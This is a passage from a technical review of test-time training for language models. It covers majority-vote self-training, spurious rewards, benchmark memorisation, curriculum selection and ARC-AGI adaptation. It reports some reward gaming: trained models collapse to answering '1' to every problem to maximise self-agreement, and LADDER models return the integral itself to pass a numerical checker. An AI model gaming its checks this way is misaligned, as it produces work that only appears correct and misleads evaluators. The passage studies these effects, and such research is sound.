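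Wang and colleagues report the score at the end of a fixed amount of training instead of the best score along the way. This is the right choice for judging what a developer without the answers could achieve, because such a developer can observe only how often the model's responses agree, and agreement rises whether accuracy is improving or collapsing. The same divergence between agreement and accuracy appeared when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on the majority vote worked as well as training on the true answers, but later agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried many settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

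A developer can guard against this by watching the score on other, labeled questions of the same kind and stopping when it drops. Poorly chosen settings can also make the training fail outright, as Zuo and colleagues found when they ran TTRL on AIME 2024 with an unsuitable sampling temperature (which controls how random the responses are) or batch size. Labeled practice questions would help the developer find good values, but those values may not work on the test.

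The size of the test may matter too. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of their problems for 600 steps each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only slightly and locally, and they measured about half as much change with 32 problems as with 512. They therefore consider test-time training on a small benchmark a safe use of the method. Size can't be the only factor, though, since in other studies TTRL collapsed on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and worked well on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

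The model's existing knowledge seems to matter more. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Its score rose by 45 points on the easiest level, from 25.9% to 71.2%, and by 17 points on the hardest, from 22.3% to 39.2%. Majority voting can only select among answers that the model already produces, so it helps less where right answers are rare. Before training, the model scored only slightly higher on the easiest problems than on the hardest, so it must have been failing for some reason other than difficulty. Its responses also became much shorter with training.

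Mistral-Nemo on AIME 2024 is the extreme case, solving fewer than 1% of the problems before training and none afterwards. When He and colleagues trained models on their full set of problems, they found a related difference between model families. The rewards for a pretrained Llama model had become almost entirely wrong by step 40. The same happened to a pretrained Qwen model at about step 200, while a Qwen model with earlier training on worked reasoning had more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. If models differ this much in how well they can learn from their own votes, access to the same test questions will raise some developers' scores far more than others'.

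### Attempts to improve the vote

Several groups have tried to recover correct answers that lose the vote. In an example from *Beyond Majority Voting* with eight responses, the wrong answer B gets three votes, the correct answer D gets two, and three other answers get one each. The model had low confidence in its responses for B and high confidence in those for D, so weighting each vote by confidence makes D the label. *Beyond Majority Voting* combines this weighting with a second change, which gives different groups of responses different labels, and reports average scores 1.8 to 4.4 points above plain TTRL for four models.

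Mehrish and Vascon's method, CoRE, also uses the reasoning. It links responses that reach the same answer, strengthens a link if the two texts are similar and the model was confident in both, and takes its label from the group whose members support one another most. The number of votes still matters a great deal. Without the confidence scores, 8 right responses can beat 24 wrong ones only if the links among them are (24 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 3.3, times as strong. With the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon measured between right and wrong responses, links of roughly equal strength are enough.

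Across the 42 combinations, CoRE gained 21.7 points on average and plain voting gained 20.4, a small improvement for a considerably more elaborate rule. CoRE's largest advantage was 7.5 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA-Diamond, but the scores were 28.7% with CoRE and 21.2% with plain voting on a test where guessing gives 25%. CoRE has a clearer benefit in speed. In the three cases where Mehrish and Vascon compared the learning curves, it reached the final accuracy of plain voting in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

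CoRE relies on the model being more confident when it is right. If the model often makes the same mistake with confidence, both its confidence and the vote count point to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that no method can generally detect such a mistake without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks like a decisive right one. Their method therefore deals only with votes close enough for chance to decide. It makes smaller updates on those questions, and if a later vote contradicts an earlier unanimous answer, it returns to the earlier one. With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 10.9% under plain TTRL. On AIME 2025, where the same model had almost no right answers to begin with, the improved method collapsed too.

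## How much of the self-training gain comes from the test questions themselves

When a developer trains a model on its own answers to a test, the score can rise for three reasons. The model may learn to answer in the form and length that the scoring program accepts. It may get better at all questions of that kind, or it may get better at the particular questions on the test, which is the only one of the three improvements that requires access to those questions.

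Adding a fourth score to Dubey's three separates these parts. Call it base*, the score of the untrained model when it has a good prompt, enough room to finish its answers and a program that reads them correctly. Then

test − base = (base* − base) + (extra − base*) + (test − extra)

The bracketed terms are the gain from form, the gain in general skill and the test-specific gain. Studies of self-training usually report only the test and base scores, so estimates of the three gains have to draw on several experiments.

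### Answers that the scorer can read

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, using TTRL, their method of training on majority votes, and recorded the length of its responses in tokens. The last column is an illustrative calculation.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after | Share cut off before training, if the rest had the trained length |
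|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 | 70% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 | 61% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 | 60% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 | 43% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 | 37% |

The untrained model wrote its longest responses on the easiest problems and scored lower on them than on levels 2 to 4, most likely because it often failed to stop. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and any that reached the limit before giving an answer counted as wrong.

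The last column assumes that each response before training either ran to the limit or was as long as the trained model's average. On level 1, the limit would then have cut off 70% of responses, and the model would have been right in 86% of those it finished. If it had finished the rest and been right equally often, then on levels 1 to 3 it would have scored higher before training than after, and on level 4 almost as high. Even on level 5, cut-off responses would explain about three quarters of the gain.

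The true share is probably smaller, because a model is more likely to finish the problems it can solve. Some responses may also have given an answer and then kept generating text until they reached the limit. But the calculation shows that a gain of 45 points on easy problems need not involve any new mathematical ability.

Changing the prompt can also produce large gains without training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made models begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.2% to 60.4% on MATH-500 and the 7B version from 49.4% to 64.4%, although neither model could run code. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reports a 19.4% improvement for the 7B model from a prompt unrelated to mathematics.

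Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had reported much lower starting scores than the models' developers or standardised evaluations had. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under a proper evaluation. Chandak and colleagues conclude that better prompts, answer parsing, sampling settings and token limits could have produced the same gains.

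Models that already format their answers properly give a better idea of how much self-training helps beyond fixing formatting. Wang and colleagues (2026) chose instruction-tuned models partly to keep formatting out of their results. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct gained only a little, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 17.1 points. Zuo and colleagues measured almost the same gain for the Llama model, 17.7 points.

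Zuo and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had extensive training in long reasoning, and allowed it 32,768 tokens per response. Its score rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, or about five more problems out of 30, and from 81.6% to 88.9% on AMC. On MATH-500, it gained only 1.3 points, from 89.6%. Changes in the form of its answers are unlikely to explain the AIME gain, though some of its longest responses may still have reached the token limit.

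### Training on some questions and testing on others

If self-training improves general skill, it should also raise scores on questions the model didn't train on. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and scored it on the others. They report substantial improvements on all of them and conclude that TTRL doesn't rely on overfitting. So part of the gain isn't specific to the test questions, but this experiment doesn't measure how large that part is.

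In the experiment with difficulty levels, the five versions of the small model, each trained and tested on one level, scored 64% on average. A version trained on all 500 problems scored 73%. This suggests that training on some questions helped the model answer others, though the amount of training may also have differed.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three collections of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 17,398 from DAPO, and 919 from AIME contests between 1983 and 2023. They then tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which it had trained on. The average score across the three tests peaked at about double its starting value, whichever collection the model had trained on.

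With the MATH and older AIME problems, this peak was about as high as with training on the correct answers. The MATH run also raised the MATH-500 score by about as much as training on the correct answers did. This comparison is especially useful because the 500 test problems and the 12,000 training problems come from the same dataset and are nearly matched. So for this model, a large gain on MATH-500 doesn't require access to the test questions. Some of the doubling may again be a gain from form, since responses were limited to 3,072 tokens here too.

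In the DAPO run, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then fell sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model wrote incoherent text and gave the answer 1 to every problem. Rewarding agreement encourages this, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. The MATH run also collapsed if it went through the problems more than twice.

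Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy fell on a small set of labeled problems (1% of DAPO was enough). Another was to take all the majority votes from the original model instead of the one being trained. A third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. A developer without the test questions can therefore get most of these gains from other questions, but needs to take more care to avoid collapse.

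Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a different reward that needs no votes. It is called self-certainty, and measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible next token as equally likely:

r = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

Here T is the length of the response, pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at step t, and U is the uniform distribution. A confident model gets a high reward whether or not its answer is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared self-certainty with majority voting over long training runs. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable with majority voting, and it collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics with both, although its rewards kept rising.

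He and colleagues had a better result with self-certainty on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Of five label-free rewards, self-certainty and majority voting were the slowest to degrade. Self-certainty did not collapse within one pass through DAPO, but it improved the model less. How long such training remains useful seems to depend heavily on the model.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues challenged these results by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of separate problems, using rewards that carried progressively less useful information. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers that matched a majority vote, collected once before training, raised it by 27.1 points, and rewarding any response that put its answer in the requested box raised it by 13.8 points.

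They next picked problems on which the majority vote was wrong and rewarded the model only for giving those wrong answers. The score rose by 24.1 points. Finally, they gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, and the score rose by 21.4 points. So this model could make most of its gain without any information about which answers were right.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model writing code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, inventing the output because it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those responses and in 28.0% of the others. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the net gain came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

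To test this explanation, they withheld rewards from any response that contained code. Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping, as they had expected, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the only cause. They suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so rewarding them reinforces largely correct reasoning, and that the model also learns to give an answer the program can read.

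Random rewards favour no response on average, so the gains from them need another explanation. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities. They argue that clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. When they turned it off, the model no longer improved reliably.

The same rewards usually failed on Llama and OLMo2 models. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it consistently helped the Qwen models but usually did nothing for the others. However, Zuo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report gains for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The runs by Shao and colleagues lasted 100 steps and used different settings, which may explain the disagreement.

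Later work suggests that this is not limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on prompts with random tokens in place of the question, again with random rewards. When each prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the final answer on its own line, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

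This is strong evidence about the first two parts of the gain. The model improved by up to 48 points without seeing any real questions during this training, so none of that improvement can be specific to the test. The model must already have been able to solve many of the problems, and the training made it use that ability more often.

### Answers the model may already have memorised

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain the gains on Qwen models differently, arguing that the models had seen common benchmarks during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports the main evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could for only 3.8%.

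A model that can reproduce a question may also have memorized its answer, because web pages often print the two together. To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any chosen length and difficulty. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond its starting ability, but random and wrong rewards did not. Rewards based on majority votes fall between these cases because only some of the votes are right.

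*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, some of the apparent gain from exposure to the questions alone comes from answers that were in the pretraining data, which later training made the model more likely to recall.

Memorised answers also distort the split into three parts. If a model has stored the answers to 100 of 500 test questions but seldom recalls them, training on other mathematics questions might make it recall them more often. The extra score would then rise, and the gain would look like general skill but would not appear on new questions. Subtracting the extra score from the test score would not reveal the problem, because both versions would benefit from the same memory. Only a test that the model can't have memorised prevents this.

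The AIME 2025 questions postdate the training data of the Qwen2.5 models. Shao and colleagues found that on AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, the effects of all rewards other than the one for correct answers ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the results on generated arithmetic.

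TTRL nevertheless raised scores on AIME 2025 for the two strongest Qwen2.5 Instruct models that Wang and colleagues (2026) tested. Memorized answers can't explain those gains, although each gain is only two or three problems.

The debate remains open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) considers the datasets it used for training uncontaminated because none of them appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't rule out memory of the test, and the paper notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination from the similarity between the training and validation parts of MATH. The paper also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and doesn't give the model useful information.

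*Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, in which stronger models benefit from random rewards whether or not they are Qwen models. The review calls the question unsettled because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also says that the conditions under which training without labels works are unsettled.

### Estimating the test-specific part

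Comparing TTRL with models trained on other questions can give a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from the test questions. Zuo and colleagues list several models that had a similar starting point and that other groups trained on labeled problems. All scores are for one answer per question, generated without random sampling.

| Model | Labeled training problems | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
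|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | none | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 |
| LIMR-7B | 1,400 | 32.5 | 63.8 | 78.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zero-7B | 8,900 | 26.7 | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 8,900 | 43.3 | 62.7 | 80.0 |
| PRIME-Zero-7B | 230,000 | 16.7 | 62.7 | 83.8 |
| TTRL on each test's own questions | none | 43.3 | 67.5 | 84.2 |

The best of four models trained on other questions matched TTRL on AIME 2024 and scored 3.7 points lower on AMC and 0.4 points lower on MATH-500. TTRL's gains on these tests were 26.6, 28.9 and 33.6 points, so most of each gain was available without the test questions. But this comparison may understate how much the test questions contributed, because the other models had correct answers to learn from, and picking the best of the four favours them further.

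Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority-vote answers, without the advantage of correct ones. Using only questions from outside the test, they raised its MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 76.5%, 7.7 points below TTRL. They warn that the two methods are not directly comparable, because they used many more questions and did not update the votes during training. Still, the two comparisons suggest that the test-specific gain on MATH-500 is between zero and about 8 points, or at most a quarter of the total gain. This range is an estimate rather than a strict bound, and it applies to one model on a test it may have partly memorised.

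For models that already answer in the right form, the total gain sets a firmer limit on the test-specific part, which can't be larger than the total unless training on similar questions would have lowered the score. For the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7 billion parameters and with specialised mathematics training, the limit is about 5 points on MATH-500 and 7 to 10 on AMC. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, it is about 17 points, and nobody has established how much of that gain is general.

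Majority voting also reduces the influence of form, because unreadable responses aren't counted. Shafayat and colleagues compared the majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after it trained on a test's questions. The majority answers improved by a noticeable but fairly small amount, and by more on bigger tests. Much of the usual gain in pass@1 therefore seems to come from giving readable answers and choosing the majority answer more consistently.

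He and colleagues report a larger effect. Their trained model averages 68.1% on a single attempt, while the original model's vote over 1,024 attempts scores 50.8%. They say the test was AIME 2024, but the trained score matches the one Zuo and colleagues report for AMC. Whichever test it was, part of the 17-point difference could come from shorter responses after training, if the original model seldom finished its correct solutions to some problems.

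To test this directly, researchers could take 1,000 new problems from one source, split them randomly into two halves, and train one copy of the same model on each half, using the same method and number of steps. They would then score both copies on both halves. For each half, the test score would come from the copy trained on that half, and the extra score from the copy trained on the other. A good prompt and a generous token limit would keep the form of the answers from dominating the result, and using new problems would rule out memorized answers.

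Such an experiment needs many questions. Suppose that, compared with training on the other half, training on the same half corrects 15% of the answers and makes 10% wrong. The test-specific gain is then 5 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points for one half and 1.6 for both together. On a test of 30 questions, the standard error would be 9 points. The experiment would also need repeated training runs, because two runs on the same questions can end with different scores.

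He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 and another on DAPO's roughly 17,000, using majority votes for both, and tested each on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The AMC copy improved on both tests and stayed stable, while the DAPO copy improved and then declined. The AMC copy's gain on AIME is further evidence of a general effect. But the two training sets differed in size and source, so comparing the copies' AMC scores can't isolate the benefit of training on AMC's own questions.

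If He and colleagues are right that training on a few dozen questions changes a model little beyond those questions, the test-specific share of the gain should be larger on a 30-question contest than on MATH-500. The MATH-500 estimate would then be too low for small tests. TTRL and Oat-Zero scored the same on AIME 2024, which gives no sign of a larger share, but the test has too few questions to rule out a test-specific gain of 10 points or more.

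## Choosing or generating training data to fit the test questions

Self-training relies on the model's own guesses, so it fails when most of them are wrong. A developer can avoid this problem by using the test questions as search queries or templates to find or create other questions whose answers are available or easy to check. The model then learns from correct answers, even though the developer never sees the test labels.

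The developer can get such examples in three ways. They can search a labeled collection for problems that resemble the test questions, have a model write variations of the test questions and then check the solutions, or, for some tests such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, use the solved examples included in each question.

### Searching for similar problems

In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) point out that the idea of updating a model with data relevant to each test item is almost as old as machine learning, and they apply it to language models. For each test item, they searched a huge database for the most similar texts, its nearest neighbours, and fine-tuned the model on them before applying it to the item. The method used 50 neighbours per item, according to *Reproducibility Report* (2025), which describes a later attempt to reproduce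 the work with 20. Hardt and Sun scored the model on how well it predicted text, a task that has no separate question and answer.

For exam questions, this kind of fine-tuning needs a collection with full worked solutions, and even those can do harm. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the test questions of two mathematics contests, using solutions written by a stronger model. Even with the test answers in its training data, the model's accuracy first fell close to zero and started rising only after hundreds of training steps. At first the model copied only superficial habits, such as writing "Wait" repeatedly.

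Hübotter and colleagues therefore switched to reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell whether an attempt is right. They gathered about 265,000 training tasks from public sources and removed those that overlapped with the test sets. A program compares the model's answers to mathematics problems with the correct number, a small language model judges whether its answers to general questions match a reference, and unit tests run its code on cases with known results. For each benchmark, the researchers then used the unlabeled test questions to select 1,000 tasks, which they call a test-time curriculum, and rewarded the model for solving them.

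Simply taking the most similar tasks could fill the curriculum with near-copies of one another. The selection rule, SIFT, instead adds whichever task most reduces the remaining uncertainty about a test question, defined as

σ² = 1 − sᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹s

Here s lists the similarity of each selected task to the test question, S holds the similarities among the selected tasks, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant set to 0.1. The similarities come from the model's internal representations of the questions. If the first selected task has a similarity of 0.8 to the test question, the uncertainty is 0.42. Adding an exact copy of that task would reduce the uncertainty only to 0.39. Adding a task with a similarity of 0.6 to the test question but only 0.2 to the first task would reduce it to 0.22, so SIFT would select this task over the copy.

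For comparison, Hübotter and colleagues trained the same models on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the whole collection. The table shows the models' average pass@1 scores over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. The last column uses unrounded scores.

| Model | Untrained | Random tasks | Selected tasks | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 4.4 |
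| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.3 | 46.9 | 49.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.5 | 29.8 | 31.8 | 2.0 |

Random tasks alone produced between two thirds and four fifths of the total gain. Selection helped Qwen3-8B most consistently on programming contests, where it raised the score from 27.8% to 33.4% on Codeforces and from 22.7% to 29.3% on CodeElo. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training on the selected tasks gave slightly lower scores than training on random ones on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

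The total gains are somewhat too high because Hübotter and colleagues scored the models on the test every ten steps and reported the best smoothed result, which a developer without the labels couldn't identify. Both trained versions benefit from this, so the comparison between them should be less distorted.

Some of the total gain may also come from the form of the answers. Hübotter and colleagues propose a lower limit on the improvement in reasoning:

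final accuracy − (initial accuracy ÷ initial share of readable answers)

If a model starts at 24% and the scoring program can read 80% of its answers, then 30% of the readable answers are right. Assuming the unreadable answers were no more likely to be right, the model's reasoning was right at most 30% of the time. If it finishes at 45%, at least 15 of the 21 points gained come from better reasoning. By this measure, Qwen3-8B's reasoning improved substantially.

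### Does the search need the exact questions?

The gain from selection, 2.0 to 4.4 points, is probably an upper limit on the part that depends on using the test questions themselves, because a curriculum selected with other questions from the same source would presumably do at least as well as a random one. Hübotter and colleagues report no results for such a curriculum, so how much of the gain it would produce is unknown.

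Hübotter and colleagues got only a fraction of the improvement on Codeforces and CodeElo when they drew random tasks from the programming part of the collection alone, so knowing a benchmark's subject isn't enough to get all of it. Knowing the source of the test questions might be, because the collection includes the training portions of Codeforces and MATH, and a developer can pick those knowing only the benchmark's name.

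Other results suggest that having the exact test questions might help a little. Hübotter and colleagues scored each trained Qwen3-8B model on all the benchmarks, and the best score on each benchmark came from the model whose curriculum they had selected for it. This held even between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two editions of the same contest, though each has only 30 problems. For AIME 2025, they also trained 30 models, each on a curriculum selected for one problem, and together these did better than the model trained on one curriculum for all the problems. On GPQA-Diamond, separate curricula for biology, physics and chemistry made almost no difference.

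A model trained directly on the test questions and their answers learned slightly faster and reached a higher score than one trained on selected tasks. On AIME 2025, a curriculum of selected tasks beat self-training with majority-vote rewards for Qwen3-8B (41.7% vs. 30.0%), but did worse for the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct (45.8% vs. 55.8%). Hübotter and colleagues suspect that the stronger model had too little left to learn from the task collection. Qwen3-8B achieved its best mathematics scores when it trained on the curriculum first and with majority votes afterwards.

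### Paraphrasing the test questions

Where no suitable collection exists, a model can write the training questions itself. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the model's majority answer to a test question as a pseudo-label, then prompts the model to reword the question while keeping the answer the same. It does this only if between 12.5% and 87.5% of the responses agree with the majority answer, which excludes questions that are very easy for the model or that it answers almost at random.

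The model trains on the original and reworded questions in two ways. One takes a separate majority vote for each wording. The other pools the responses to all the wordings into a single vote, so the model learns to give the same answer however the question is phrased. Nothing outside the model checks the answers, so training doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes under every wording.

Qwen3-4B averaged 31.7% on four benchmarks before training, 54.0% after training on majority votes for the original questions, and 61.5% after training that also included paraphrases. Across eight models, adding paraphrases raised the average by 1.4 to 7.5 points over majority voting alone. The total gains again include some improvement in the form of the answers, since several models started well below the 25% expected from guessing on the science questions.

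The benefit of paraphrasing also depends on the limits for agreement. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 85.0% with plain voting and 90.3% with paraphrases. With four other choices of limits, it scored between 86.2% and 88.7% with paraphrases, an advantage of 1.2 to 3.7 points instead of 5.3. A developer without the labels couldn't tell which limits would work best.

### Practising on variations with a checker

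The results are very different when a program can check the answers. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, used the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals. To solve an integral, one must find a function whose rate of change is the given expression. Their method handles each test question separately:

1. Have the model write easier variations of the integral, then easier variations of those, up to three levels down.
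2. Have it attempt the variations, and reward the solutions that pass a numerical check.
3. Use the trained model to answer the test question.
4. Restore the original parameters before moving to the next question.

Simonds and Yoshiyama found that when they simply asked the model for easier versions of a question, many were repetitive. They therefore suggested three to five specific changes each time, such as lowering an exponent, and told the model to think like different mathematicians.

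In their example, the original integral is ∫(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx, and a variation two levels down is ∫1/(x² + 1) dx. The two integrals are the same because the original denominator equals (x² + 1)², so a model that has learned to solve the second only needs to notice the simplification to solve the first. The variation between them, ∫x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx, is harder than either. Such errors are common, and in one set of experiments about 8% of the variations were effectively unsolvable. The unsolvable ones waste computing time but do little harm, because the model earns no reward for failing to solve them.

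The checker picks five random points and, over a short interval around each, compares the change in the proposed solution with a numerical estimate of the integral. For 1/(x² + 1) between 1 and 1.1, the numerical estimate is 0.0476. The correct solution, arctan x, rises by 0.0476 over that interval, so it passes. The incorrect solution ½ ln(x² + 1) rises by 0.0499, about 5% too much, and fails because the checker allows a difference of only 1%.

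A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on variations of integrals from a separate training set scored 73% on the exam. Training on variations of each test question raised this to 90%. Because the first version had already trained on other integrals, the 17-point difference isolates the effect of using the test questions better than most before-and-after comparisons do. It is still imperfect, because the second version also received more training and the training integrals may not have matched those on the exam.

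AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, applies the same idea to formal mathematics by training on variations of a single target problem. A proof checker verifies every step of each attempted proof. Anyone with the problem statement and the checker can tell whether a proof is correct, so there is no secret answer to withhold.

### Why a checker makes withheld answers nearly irrelevant

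If a program can check answers to the test questions themselves, the developer can produce the missing labels. Suppose a model solves a certain integral in only 1% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

which is 99.3% for 500 attempts. A majority vote would almost certainly discard an answer that appears in 1% of the responses, but a checker identifies it. The developer can then submit that answer or train on it. Withholding the official answers protects only the questions that the model almost never solves, and practice on easier variations can reduce their number.

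The checker has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare. In this example, if it also accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong. Training can make this worse by rewarding the model for wrong answers that the checker accepts. Simonds and Yoshiyama's models sometimes gave the integral itself as the solution, which passed the numerical comparison without being solved. The researchers had to add filters to reject such answers, and they used the official solutions for the final scores on the exam.

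Many questions can't be checked this way. A developer can substitute a solution back into an equation or run a program on examples, though passing a few examples doesn't prove the program correct. But a question about a historical fact or a medical diagnosis has no comparable test, so a developer who has only the question has to rely on the model's guesses or another source of answers.

### Solved examples inside ARC-AGI puzzles

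Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the second grid is the result of applying some rule to the first. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Only the result for the new grid is withheld, so training on the demonstration pairs means training on labelled examples of the same rule that the question tests.

A developer can turn a few pairs into much more training data. With three pairs, hiding each result in turn gives three practice puzzles. Rotating and mirroring the grids in all eight ways gives 24, and swapping colours gives many more. In 2024, a system by Akyürek and colleagues solved 5 tasks without such training and 29 with it, according to *ARC-AGI and Small Models*.

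The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, published by Guan Wang and colleagues in June 2025, attracted wide attention because it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private puzzles (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*), where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 (*ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*). The drop from 41% to 32% may be partly because the semi-private puzzles are harder.

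ARC Prize then changed parts of the model and its training to see which mattered. The hierarchical design that gave the model its name made little difference. Repeatedly refining its answers mattered more, especially during training. Training on other puzzles helped only to a limited extent, and most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the evaluation tasks. The model's training data had included the demonstration pairs of those tasks, so training on these pairs alone preserved most of its ability.

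A smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, depends even more clearly on the exact puzzles. It receives each puzzle's identifier along with the grid, and learns during training what to do for each identifier. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing the correct identifier with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. In this design, training on similar puzzles can't substitute for training on the puzzle itself. The same study found that combining answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 points over a single attempt.

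Training on other puzzles first can reduce the training needed on the test puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a model that first trained on 1,280 public tasks for more than 700,000 steps, or 48 hours on four high-end processors. During the competition, it needed only 12,500 more steps on the new puzzles' demonstrations to score 6.67% on semi-private tasks. Adjusting only the puzzle identifiers was not enough, so the developers updated all of the model's parameters. *How to Train Your HRM* adds a final stage that trains a separate model for each puzzle.

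Training on the demonstrations does not by itself inflate a score, because anyone who used the system on a new puzzle would supply its demonstrations too.

### ARC-AGI in late 2026

Competitors had largely solved ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private puzzles and that the best score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The developers had not seen these puzzles; they submitted programs that ran offline and received the puzzles, including the demonstrations, only during the test. Systems can therefore adapt to each question even when the test set is fully hidden from their developers.

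Systems can now adapt without changing a model's parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several AI agents independently write and test programs that carry out a puzzle's transformation, and another agent reviews and revises their solutions. The demonstration pairs can rule out programs that fail to reproduce them, but a program that passes this check may still have the wrong rule for the final grid.

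ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with interactive games that have no stated rules or goals. It supplies no solved examples, and ARC Prize keeps a hidden set of games to prevent memorisation. Frieder's system trains no parameters on the test games. Its agents try short series of actions and save the rules they discover in files, which helped the system score 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

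### Comparing the gains and costs

Each gain below shows how much one kind of training data improved scores over a relevant alternative. The gains are not directly comparable because the models and tests differ.

| Training data | What checks the answers | Measured gain | Are the exact questions necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved problems | existing answers or unit tests | 2.0–4.4 points over random problems | probably not for most of the gain |
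| Paraphrases | majority vote | 1.4–7.5 points over voting on the originals | unclear |
| Variations of each integral | numerical check | 17 points over practice on separate integrals | yes, for this extra step |
| ARC-AGI demonstrations | results supplied with the puzzle | from 5 to 29 solved tasks | yes, to learn each puzzle's rule |

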